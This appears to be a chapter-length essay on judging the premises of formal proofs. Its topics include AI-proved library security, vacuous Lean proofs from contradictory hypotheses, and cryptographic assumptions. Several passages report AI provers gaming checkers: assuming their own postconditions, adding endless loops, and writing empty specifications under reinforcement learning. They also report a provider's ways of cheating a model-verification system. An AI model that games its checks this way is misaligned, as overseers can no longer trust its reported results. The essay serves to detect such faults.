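Böhme concludes that nobody can list in advance every property a secure system needs, and proposes extending the model after each new attack to include whatever the attack used, then repairing the system. An assessor can also use past attacks to check the model before another attack happens. Timing, error messages, power consumption and access to shared memory have all leaked secrets, so the assessor can ask whether the model covers each of them.

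### The 123 verified libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic, which carried out the project with the company Theorem, sells Claude, so it is an interested party. The result is a good one for practising how to list premises.

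The conclusion is the first thing to copy down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it fails. The proofs are that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the result both as no memory errors and, more broadly, as no failures on any input up to 64 MB. Neither report implies that a library computes the right answers.

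The conclusion also covers only 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. An application may reach code that no theorem covers if it calls other functions, calls the same ones in a different order, or processes a file of 64 MB or more.

The model describes a single-threaded program that runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget. The program is statically linked, so it and its libraries form one file. OpenNET notes that problems with threading, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour therefore remain possible. An assessor should add the absence of such problems to the list of premises.

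Most users do not run the libraries this way, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). They use x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, while the proofs concern programs linked to musl, a simpler C library. Even a function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version of glibc that Leip examined, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version from musl. A company that runs the libraries on x86 can take the proofs as evidence that the source code has no such errors, but it has no proof about the program on its own machines.

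The software version is another premise. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs during the project and prepared fixes for them. A proof about the repaired code does not apply to the older version that a customer may still be running. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no changes and specifications for targets it could not prove. The specifications are useful because readers can see some of the failures.

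Anthropic had less freedom to choose the conclusion than the robot vendor, because the project translated existing fuzz tests into formal statements. But Anthropic did choose the processor and the C library. RISC-V is a sensible place to start because it is easier to model than x86, but this choice means the proofs don't describe most people's machines.

The project also shows how to test whether a formal description matches a real system. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that known edge cases caused all the differences, which amount to roughly 850 programs. If the proof's description of CPython was inaccurate in those cases, the proof could not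 have revealed the differences.

Leip's own project, at the security firm Zellic, produced a proof about an x86 program that uses glibc. Leip says the proof assumes that the processor is the specific one in the team's test machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The conclusion also allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its main part. Leip mentions a few further conditions without naming them, so an assessor would have to look for those in the formal statement.

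A list of premises can be much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code of the messaging protocol Signal. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of what the processor's instructions do. At 50 lines to a page, an assessor would have to read about 520 pages instead of 130,000. They would still need to find out whether real processors behave as described.

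### Stating how large each gap is

A prover can save the assessor much of this work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system for people who pay to use an AI model over the internet and can't see which model answers them. A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model. In this system, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof is meant to show that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the commitment. Song's threat model allows the provider to be fully malicious.

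Song labels every technical claim as a definition, mathematical proof, Lean proof, assumption, measurement on named hardware, estimate or open question. An assessor can collect the explicit assumptions by searching for their label. Song also discloses in the abstract that a step in the argument for secrecy is still open for a newer, faster version of the system.

Song also states how much a provider could get away with. The checker examines randomly chosen pieces of the computation, so it can't detect every small deviation. At the default settings, a provider may skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the generated words and word fragments, in every response, and still pass. If half of the computation in a pool is bad, each sample misses it with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴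 attempts then has a chance of at most 2⁻⁴¹. Customers can demand a stricter limit, but the proof takes more work:

| Fraction of bad computation at which the guarantee begins | Samples in all three pools | Work needed for the proof, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song gives similar figures for some forms of cheating that the system does not try to prevent. One is ignoring the parts of a long text that have little influence on the answer. When the system observed only the outputs, this saved a measured 34–55% of the computation at most on one model, for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

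Another method is to set the model's internal record of the earlier text to zero above a certain layer, so that the later calculations are consistent with one another but use almost none of that text. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the text, while the system might count only about 4% of the computation as bad. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers. Song excludes this method as exotic because a provider would use it only to satisfy the system's own checks. That is a weak reason when the provider is an interested prover, since it would want to satisfy the checks with little computation. Because Song discloses the exclusion and its size, an assessor can raise this objection before relying on the proof.

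## Checking that the premises are consistent and the theorem is not empty

Even a complete list may contain premises that can't all be true. Suppose the robot vendor adds a claim from its sales brochure that the robot covers its 60 m delivery round in 20 seconds. The robot would have to average 3 m/s, but line 1 limits it to 2 m/s. Any statement can be proved from contradictory premises, so the vendor can prove that the robot always stops in time, and also that it never stops.

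Let P be the statement "the robot sometimes moves faster than 2 m/s", which follows from the brochure, and let C be any statement. If P is true, then "P or C" is true. But line 1 implies that P is false, so C must be true.

A proof checker is right to accept this. The argument is valid because its premises can't all be true, so there is no case in which they are true and the conclusion is false. A checker that rejected the last step would also have to reject ordinary proofs by elimination. But the proof is vacuous, meaning that it is correct only because its premises contradict each other or its conclusion is empty (true in every case, like "the robot stops or it does not stop"). The checker reports neither fault, so the assessor has to look for both.

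### A word with period zero

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines 13 versions of five problem collections that developers use to test AI provers in Lean. An early version of one collection, CombiBench, mistranslated a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist.

The problem concerns an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats after N letters and not sooner, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the endless word. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist. For example, the word aabaabaab… repeats after 3 letters, which is more than 2¹, so there should be at least one ubiquitous word. The letter a is one, because aa, ab and ba all occur.

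To express "and not sooner", the translation required that the word not have period N′ for any N′ smaller than N. A word has period k if shifting it by k places leaves it unchanged. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so every word has period 0. Since N is at least 3, the requirement also applies to N′ = 0, so no word can meet it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a language model's proof that uses this contradiction. In a few lines, the proof derives that the word both has and does not have period 0, then concludes the theorem without any reasoning about ubiquitous words. The same lines would have proved that there are a million ubiquitous words, or none. Requiring only that the word have no period N′ with 0 < N′ < N fixes the fault. A mathematician could easily miss it, because in ordinary usage a period is always positive.

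### Finding a case in which every premise holds

No program can decide for every set of premises whether it is consistent, so an assessor needs several tests. One is to look for a single case in which all the premises are true, since contradictory premises have no such case. An assessor could have tried the CombiBench translation on the word aabaabaab…, with n = 1 and N = 3. This word has period 3 and does not have period 1 or 2, but it also has period 0, so the last premise fails. One failure does not prove a contradiction, but every word has period 0, so the premise fails for every word.

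A program called a model finder can do the searching. It looks for a structure, usually a small one, in which all the statements on a list are true. In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler proved that a certain method detects compilers that secretly insert malicious code into the programs they translate, and he ran a model finder on the assumptions of his proofs. Finding such a structure shows that the assumptions are consistent, but not that they are true of real compilers. Failing to find one shows little, because some consistent statements are true together only in infinite structures, which this kind of search can't find.

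The case also has to resemble those the proof is meant for. A robot that stands still in an empty room satisfies all of the vendor's original premises, because it has nobody to detect and no need to brake. This shows that the premises are consistent, but it might still be impossible to satisfy them all once a person enters the room. A better case is a robot moving at 2 m/s that meets someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s.

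The assessor can also try to derive a contradiction from the premises. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do this with Lean's automatic proof methods, which quickly find that x < 0 and x > 0 can't both hold. Deriving a contradiction proves that the premises are inconsistent, while a failed attempt is only evidence that they are consistent, and is stronger evidence if the prover is a strong one. They also recount how nobody noticed that the formal version of problem 124, on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, was weaker than he had intended until an AI prover called Aristotle found a trivial proof. An assessor could therefore give the vendor's premises to a second AI prover and ask it to derive a contradiction.

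### Replacing the conclusion

A proof that relies on contradictory premises works for any conclusion. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test for this by replacing the conclusion with a placeholder about which nothing is known and running the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other.

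This test arose from entry 7.13.5 of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work of the US standards institute NIST. The entry describes the complex numbers at which the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, equals zero. It covers the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed a list that contains every such zero, ordered so that the real parts always increase.

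No such list exists. The zeros far from the origin have imaginary parts close to 0, and every zero has a mirror image with the real and imaginary parts swapped, so some zeros have real parts as close to 0 as one likes. Whichever zero comes first on the list, another has a smaller real part and must come later, where all the real parts are supposed to be larger.

The language models that compared the Lean version with the entry judged it faithful, and Lean accepted the proof. Mei and Douglas learned of the contradiction from a review of the proof and developed the test afterwards, so its success on this entry is weak evidence that it will catch others. They also applied their vacuity checks, which include a search for trivially short proofs, to 617 statements from six research-level projects. The checks flagged 12, and experts found 4 of these defective and 8 correct. Such false alarms take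 up some of an assessor's time but do no other harm.

The test needs a finished proof, which an assessor has. Its main weakness is that it can miss contradictory premises if the proof doesn't use the contradiction. For example, the vendor's twelve-line calculation never uses the line from the brochure. The calculation no longer works if a placeholder replaces its conclusion, so the test doesn't detect the contradiction. In this case the assessor can delete the brochure's claim and keep the proof.

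The theorems that assume the 3SUM hypothesis can't be repaired this way, because they need the hypothesis. It is false and so contradicts ordinary mathematics, which means that every theorem that assumed it had contradictory premises from the start, though nobody knew for decades. The placeholder test would not have flagged the proofs, because their reductions don't use the contradiction and so the proofs were not vacuous.

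### Looking for added assumptions

A prover can also assume the difficult part of a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 10,318 problems, counting repeats across versions, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Of these, 199 were extra axioms in the problem files, all of them in ProverBench, which has 325 problems. If a file contains an axiom stating P, any prover can prove P by citing it. Lean also lets later proofs cite a theorem whose proof is just the word "sorry", which marks unfinished work.

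Lean's command for listing axioms finds both, but the assessor should also make sure Lean's core checked the theorem. Before version 4.20, a bug could make Lean report success for a theorem that its core had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

If an added axiom is true, it is one more premise for the list. If it is a false mathematical statement, it contradicts the rest of mathematics, and anything follows from it. Trying some numbers can reveal that an axiom is false. Mei and Douglas describe a false statement about power series that a collection of graduate-level problems listed as correct. According to the statement, a single constant C gives a certain bound for all small z. For the function eᶻ, one case of the bound reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|². C would then have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without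 limit as z approaches 0, so no constant is large enough.

The Lean version of this statement is false, but every language model that compared it with the original rated it faithful. Those ratings were correct, because the original is false too. Only the numerical test flagged the problem. In the same collection, the test flagged 41 statements listed as correct, and all 41 turned out to be defective. But the test can cover only some values, and it works only for statements that a computer can evaluate.

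In program verification, a command that tells the checker to assume something is equivalent to an added axiom. Models in the Verus project had used such commands to assume the postconditions they were meant to prove, so the developers compared each function's specification before and after the model's work and searched for new assume commands. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* also describes a trick that this search can't find, in which the model inserted an endless loop just before the function returned. A postcondition applies only when the function returns, so a function that never returns can't violate it. Verus now requires a proof that every loop ends.

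Searching for added assumptions doesn't find contradictions among a theorem's own hypotheses. The faulty CombiBench theorem could be proved without an extra axiom because the contradiction was in its "if" part.

### Trying a trivial program

The assessor can check whether a conclusion is empty by asking if a useless program would satisfy it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The task was a packing problem, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

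A robot that never moves satisfies the vendor's specification that it "always stops before touching a person". This is acceptable because a safety specification only has to exclude harm, but a hospital needs separate evidence that the robot delivers anything. For safety, it is more useful to look for a harmful robot that satisfies the specification. Line 6 requires only that the robot's speed reach zero while there is still a gap, so a robot that stops in time and then rolls forward into the person would satisfy it.

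Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, measure how much a specification excludes. They run a program on some inputs, record its outputs and replace these with wrong ones. A good specification rejects the wrong outputs. One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Rejected by the weak specification? |
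|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | No |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | No |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | No |

The weak specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in a non-empty list. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list, so it rejects 14 and 100 as well, but it still accepts 99 for the empty list. The method counts any output the program produces as correct, so if the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug perfectly receives the highest score.

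### Provers trained on a checker's verdict

A language model can be an interested prover even if nothing in it represents an assessor or an intention to mislead one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same task, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on whether a checker accepts the proof, a vacuous proof scores as high as a meaningful one and is often easier to find, so training makes vacuous proofs more common.

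The Dafny example comes from an experiment of this kind. A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 618 programming tasks, with another 265 held back for testing. It earned 1 point for a program the checker accepted, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed the check, and nothing if it changed the specification. Its average score on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The author read the answers to five of these tasks as they changed during training. They had become short and repetitive, and some relied on a weak postcondition or a ready-made helper function.

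Five tasks are too few to estimate how often this happened. The author then had another language model grade a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that it rated as faithful, hard enough and not giving away too much of the answer. In a new training run on these, the test score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were also harder and required a different answer format, so the fall from 0.581 does not measure the exploitation.

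The first run called the checker about 200,000 times, so it was a search like the vendor's search for acceptable premises, but on a much larger scale.

In SpecRL the model has more freedom because it writes the specification itself, for a program that already exists. The postcondition "true" holds for every program. The precondition "false" rules out every call to the function, so any promise about its results is vacuous. Without a penalty, an empty specification that passes the checker would earn 0.5 points, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails the check earns 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore give no points for these two empty forms, for added assumptions or for changes to the program. They introduced this penalty as a precaution and did not test what happens without it.

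They tested the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, using 232 programs and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without this reward, the share of wrong outputs that the specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they instead removed the reward for passing the checker, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed than before the reinforcement learning began. The model had learned to write strict specifications that were often false of the program. Even the best model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote specifications that rejected only 24.3% of the wrong outputs on average, up from 18.2%.

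The Verus project's developers trained a model on proofs that the checker had accepted, had the new model write more proofs, and trained again on those. They did not use reinforcement learning, but their method creates a similar pressure, because any vacuous proof that gets through becomes an example for the next model to imitate. The developers found small models especially prone to cheating, but they do not report how often it happened.

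Test sets also need filtering. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair system for Verus proofs on several sets of tasks, one of which contained 67 tasks after filtering. One task with an empty specification could change the success rate on that set by 1.5 percentage points.

These studies show that an assessor can't skip the tests just because the prover is a program with no motive to lie, though none of them shows how often the strongest current provers produce vacuous proofs.

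A proof can pass all the tests and still have false premises. In one of its proofs for the faster robot, the vendor assumed that nobody approaches at more than 0.6 m/s. That premise is consistent with the others, since they could all hold in a museum where every visitor walks slowly. The proof uses no added axioms, it depends on its conclusion, and the specification rules out real collisions. But people in a hospital corridor walk faster than 0.6 m/s, and the only way to discover this is to measure their speed.

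## Telling tailor-made assumptions from tested ones

An assessor can measure how fast people walk, but cryptographers often rely on premises that nobody can measure, such as the premise that ordinary computers have no fast way to find the prime factors of a large number. Nobody has proved this, and the main evidence for it is that mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and published none. A tailor-made assumption has no such record, because a prover introduces it for one proof and few people study it for any other reason. Cryptographers have argued for about twenty years over what a proof from such an assumption is worth.

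### How a security reduction works

In 1979 Michael Rabin described an encryption scheme in which Alice picks two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. To send her a message m, a number below N, Bob squares m, divides the result by N and sends the remainder c. Someone who knows p and q can quickly find the numbers below N whose squares leave the remainder c. There are normally four, including m.

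The security claim is that nobody can find such numbers without p and q, provided that factoring is hard. To prove it, suppose an attacker has a fast program that takes N and c and returns one of the four numbers. Anyone with that program could then factor N:

1. Choose a random number r below N and compute the remainder c that r² leaves.
2. Give c to the attacker's program, which returns a number s whose square leaves the same remainder.
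3. Compute the greatest common divisor of N and the difference between r and s.

If N = 77 and r = 10, the program receives 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77, and the four possible answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If it returns 32, the difference from r is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, a prime factor. If it returns 45, the same calculation gives 7. The answers 10 and 67 are useless, but the program can't be designed to favour them, because its input is 23 whichever of the four numbers is r. Each attempt therefore has a 1/2 chance of finding a factor, and the chance that twenty attempts all fail is about one in a million.

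This is a security reduction, which turns a successful attack into a solution of a problem that people believe to be hard. If the problem really is hard, the attack can't exist. Koblitz and Menezes divide such a proof into a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker, the assumptions, and the argument that a successful attacker would make one of the assumptions false. The definition of the attacker also matters here, because an attacker who can get Alice to decrypt chosen numbers can use her in step 2 instead of a program, and so find p and q.

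### Moving the assumption towards the conclusion

If the prover had not found this reduction, it could have assumed that nobody can find the four numbers without knowing p and q. The theorem would then be circular, because its premise and its conclusion would both be that nobody can undo the encryption.

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) tells a story about a subtler case. Alice announces a new signature scheme with very short signatures, and Bob asks what it assumes. Alice replies that it relies on a new hash function and a new function that only the holder of a secret can reverse. The assumption is that someone who has seen many signed messages still can't produce a valid signature on another one. Bob wonders whether this is weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. The assumption is hardly weaker, since it almost repeats the usual definition of a secure signature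 scheme.

Published assumptions usually lie between factoring and Alice's. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, remark that newcomers expect security proofs to use a few natural, extensively studied problems, but instead find a wide variety of bizarre ones. Some of these problems restate the attacker's task in slightly different terms. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, warn that the field might reach an "absurdum" where a proof assumes that the scheme itself is secure.

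### When a valid argument begs the question

Philosophers call this fault begging the question, and it is hard to define. In a sense, the premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, but if that alone made an argument circular, all of mathematics would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* therefore treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, which concerns people's reasons for believing things, rather than a logical one.

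The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, whom Mill quotes in *A System of Logic*, defined begging the question partly by the audience. An argument begs the question if its audience is unlikely to know or admit one of its premises except by inferring it from the conclusion. Whately's example is someone who uses the events recorded in a history to infer that the history is authentic, when the history is the only evidence for those events.

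*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares two modern definitions. On the objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion. On the subjective account, it does so if the arguer's own belief in a premise depends on the conclusion or on the reasons for it. Suppose two people argue that Jones is a bachelor because he is a man who has never married. A clerk who learned from municipal records that Jones never married gives a good reason. Someone who guessed from Jones's looks that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and later forgot the guess is arguing in a circle. Ritola keeps both definitions because some premises can't support a conclusion no matter who uses them.

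In judging a proof, an assessor's own reasons for accepting the premise matter more than how the prover came to believe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, an argument can resolve doubt only if it can justify its conclusion to someone who disbelieves it or is undecided. An assessor who has not yet decided whether to rely on a proof is in this position. So the proof is circular for them if they can find no reason to accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion.

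Factoring passes this test, because someone who has never heard of Rabin's scheme can have good reasons to think factoring is hard. Alice's assumption fails it. The vendor's premise that its controller "maintains protective distance at all times" also fails, unless someone has evidence for it that doesn't depend on trusting the vendor. In Ritola's similar example, a loan applicant names Mrs Smith as a reference, then vouches for her when the bank manager asks whether she can be trusted.

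Even an assumption that merely restates the conclusion can gather evidence. Naor notes that for fast ciphers such as AES, there seems to be no simpler assumption to start from than that the cipher is secure. People trust AES because cryptanalysts have tried for years to break it and failed. Those failures are direct evidence that AES is secure, so a "proof" that assumes its security would add nothing.

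### Assumptions that failed

Tailor-made assumptions have often failed quickly. One public-key encryption scheme relied on the assumption that a family of quadratic equations, with coefficients following a particular distribution, was hard to solve. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for two sets of parameters, meaning that an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps or more. A computer performing a billion steps per second would need 38 million years. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one set and 30 minutes for the other. Another scheme relied on a new problem about approximate common divisors, with parameters meant to provide 128 bits of security. Fouque and colleagues recovered its keys in a few seconds.

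In 2013 Garg, Gentry and Halevi published the first construction of an approximate multilinear map. Cryptographers hoped to use such maps to build things they couldn't build otherwise, including a method for several parties to agree on a secret key after each sends a single message, and obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable but leaves it working. The security claims relied on versions of the Diffie–Hellman assumption that an eavesdropper can't tell two parties' shared key from a random one. Four papers used four variants of a new "graded" version, and Koblitz and Menezes report that four later papers found all four variants false. The attacks in those later papers also led to attacks on several obfuscation schemes.

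A small change to a well-studied problem can make it easy to solve. In 2014 Jao and Soukharev based a signature scheme on what they called a one-sided modification of a better-known problem. In 2019 Merz, Minko and Petit observed that the modified problem is easy, which invalidated the security proof. In 2020 Boneh, Kogan and Woo introduced another variant of the same problem. Basso and colleagues solved it the following year and broke the construction that relied on it.

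Koblitz and Menezes describe about ten failures. They were looking for failures and did not count the tailor-made assumptions that have survived, so their list does not show how often such assumptions fail. Some of the survivors may have lasted only because nobody attacked them, so they are hard to count as successes.

### Why few people try to refute them

A cryptanalyst who finds a fast way to factor can read messages encrypted with Rabin's scheme. Factoring is therefore worth attacking, and decades of failed attempts are evidence that the scheme is secure. With many tailor-made assumptions, the reduction goes only one way. If the assumed problem is hard, the scheme is secure, but the problem may be easier to solve than the scheme is to break.

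Koblitz and Menezes explain why cryptanalysts have little incentive to attack such a problem. Someone who spends a year solving it removes one reason for trusting the scheme but doesn't break the scheme itself. Its promoters can say that it is still unbroken and publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. The cryptanalyst's method is then of no use to anyone, because nobody cared about the old problem for its own sake. People who foresee this will work on something else, so the new assumption may go unexamined too. The lack of a known refutation is only weak evidence for an assumption if nobody had a reason to look for one.

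Koblitz and Menezes conclude that the assumed problem should, if possible, be equivalent to breaking the scheme. But equivalence does not guarantee that the assumption will be tested quickly. In 2001 Schnorr pointed out that his blind signature scheme, in which the signer can't see what they are signing, needs a certain problem about systems of equations to be hard if the signer handles several requests at once. Solving that problem was a way to attack the scheme, but Benhamouda and colleagues did not publish a fast method for large cases until 2021, which showed that the scheme is insecure when handling such requests. Even a premise that has been studied widely for a long time can be false, as the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis in October 2026 showed.

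### Goldreich's reply

The dispute began when Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued, in *Another look at "provable security"*, that the theorem–proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. They prefer to call a security proof an "argument", because outsiders accept a proof without question but feel free to examine an argument. They still see value in such proofs, which force designers to be precise and can rule out whole categories of attack.

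In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied to an early version of the article and rejected it outright. Goldreich argued that intuition is a poor guide in cryptography because a designer can't foresee what an attacker will do, so rigorous analysis is more necessary there than in any other field. Every proof has to assume something, but Goldreich argued against simply assuming that the scheme is secure, because it is easier to judge whether one simple task is hard. The security of a whole scheme is too complicated for anyone to estimate, and its definition may even contradict itself, in which case no scheme could satisfy it.

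Goldreich's best example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These two aims seem to conflict, and the researchers who first defined such proofs wondered whether any existed for hard problems. They then showed that such proofs exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most people find one-way functions plausible because many familiar processes are hard to reverse. Twenty years later, Goldreich still knew of no other reason to believe in zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems. The reduction gave people a reason to believe something they would otherwise have doubted.

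This is a strong defence of proofs whose assumptions are simpler and more familiar than their conclusions, but it doesn't apply to Alice's proof, whose assumption is neither simpler nor more familiar. Goldreich is uneasy even about the ordinary "decisional" Diffie–Hellman assumption, because it is less simple than the related assumption that an eavesdropper can't compute the key. The two sides therefore disagree less about tailor-made assumptions than their tone suggests.

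Cryptographers disagree more about idealised components. Many proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random value for each new input. No real hash function behaves like this, and researchers have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes think the assumption is fairly harmless, because in more than two decades only contrived schemes have failed in this way. Goldreich replies that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and would abolish the random oracle model. Koblitz and Menezes are more suspicious of proofs that idealise the mathematical group, like the one for Bluetooth pairing, because real groups have structure that an attacker might use.

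The choice of idealisation can affect which scheme a designer prefers. Schnorr signatures and ECDSA are widely used signature schemes that both need a hash function and a group, usually from an elliptic curve. The classic proof for Schnorr signatures idealises the hash function, while the classic proof for ECDSA idealises the group. Going by these two proofs alone, a designer who trusts idealised hash functions but not idealised groups should choose Schnorr, and a designer with the opposite view should choose ECDSA. Both proofs are compatible with either choice, which depends on the designer's opinion of the assumptions. Goldreich's later note *On Cryptographic Assumptions* (2013) treats idealised models of every kind only as sanity checks. A scheme that fails even with ideal components is certainly bad, but nothing more follows in theory if it passes.

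Avoiding a doubtful premise can also create a new weakness. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed a signature scheme whose proof needs no random oracle. A public key consists of two numbers, n and t, and a signature s fits a message with hash value h if sʰ leaves the same remainder as t when divided by n. Bob can claim Alice's signature as his own by picking any other n and setting his t to the remainder sʰ leaves when divided by that n. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent, whose proof uses a random oracle, don't have this problem. The newer scheme's proof has a more realistic premise about hash functions, but someone running an online lottery would be safer with the older scheme.

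Proofs from new assumptions are still worth publishing, since even factoring was once a new basis for encryption. A proof identifies a problem for cryptanalysts to attack, which may be much smaller than the scheme. Goldreich describes the theorist's task as working out which assumptions imply which others, and insists that every result should name the assumption it uses. Engineers who need a working system now can't wait for that work to be finished, so they have to weigh the risk of an assumption against its benefits. The theorists who proposed multilinear maps were doing useful research, but a company that sold a product based on them in 2013 and called it provably secure would have misled its customers.

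### What it would take to refute an assumption

Naor proposed sorting assumptions by how hard it is to show that they are false, if they are. The idea is to publish a challenge, such as a large number to factor. If the assumption is false, someone should be able to solve the challenge, and everyone else should be able to check the solution. Naor distinguishes these classes:

| Class | What checking a refutation requires | Example of an assumption |
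|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short challenge and a quick check | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | A challenge that may be very long | Reversing RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Possibly running the attacker's own program many times | A given signature scheme is secure |
| None of these | No known procedure | "Knowledge of exponent" |

The top two classes differ in how the work of setting and checking the challenge grows as the assumption allows the attacker a smaller chance of success. If that chance is one in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰, the work for an efficiently falsifiable assumption grows with the exponent, 40, while the work for one that is only falsifiable may grow with the inverse of the chance, a trillion.

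Signature schemes are in the third class because a forger may choose which messages to have signed, and each choice may depend on the signatures it has already received. No fixed puzzle can replace that exchange, so the tester has to run the forger's program and answer its requests.

The "knowledge of exponent" assumption is that, given two public numbers g and h = gˣ, where x is secret, anyone who produces a pair of the form gᶻ and hᶻ must know z. If someone presents a program that produces such pairs without seeming to use z, defenders of the assumption can reply that z is hidden somewhere in the calculation. To refute the assumption, the challenger would have to show that no program could extract z.

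Under this classification, a proof is interesting if the security it establishes is not efficiently falsifiable but the assumption it starts from is. Naor admits that the classification ignores how long people have studied an assumption, but adds that publishing a challenge is a way to start that history. The classification also can't show that an assumption is true. Papers relied on the four graded Diffie–Hellman variants even though these were open to refutation.

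Naor hoped that designers would one day make falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and human users too. Such assumptions can differ greatly in how hard they are to refute. One reading from a speed gun can refute the robot vendor's premise that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. The premise that the sensor detects every person in time can also be refuted, but this takes far more testing. If the sensor misses one person in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

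Goldwasser and Kalai ask for more than a refutable assumption, since even "this scheme is secure" can be refuted by breaking the scheme. Their main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the construction whose security it supports. They prefer assumptions that a problem is hard to solve, where a computer can efficiently generate instances and check answers without interacting with the attacker. Because a proof's value depends on its assumptions, they also want those assumptions to have substantial implications for the theory of computation.

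An assessor can test independence by trying to state the premise without mentioning the product. "Nobody walks faster than 1.5 m/s in this corridor" makes sense to someone who has never seen the robot, but "The controller maintains protective distance" does not. An independent premise can still be false, as the vendor's figure of 0.6 m/s is, even though it passes the same test.

### Questions to put to a premise

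An assessor can put the same questions to premises from very different proofs:

| Question | Factoring is hard | Alice's scheme can't be forged | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who studied it before this proof? | Generations of mathematicians | Nobody | People who study pedestrians |
| Who would gain by refuting it? | Anyone who wants fame or other people's messages | Few people until the scheme is widely used | A competitor or an injured person |
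| What would refute it? | The factors of a published number | A forged signature | One reading from a speed gun |
| Is it weaker than the conclusion? | In Naor's sense, yes | No | Yes |

Studies of a similar premise don't count as studies of this one, because the one-sided modification failed while the better-known premise it resembled had not been refuted. A long record counts for more if the people who tried and failed to refute the premise would have gained by succeeding and would have told others, since a thief who can factor large numbers might keep it secret.

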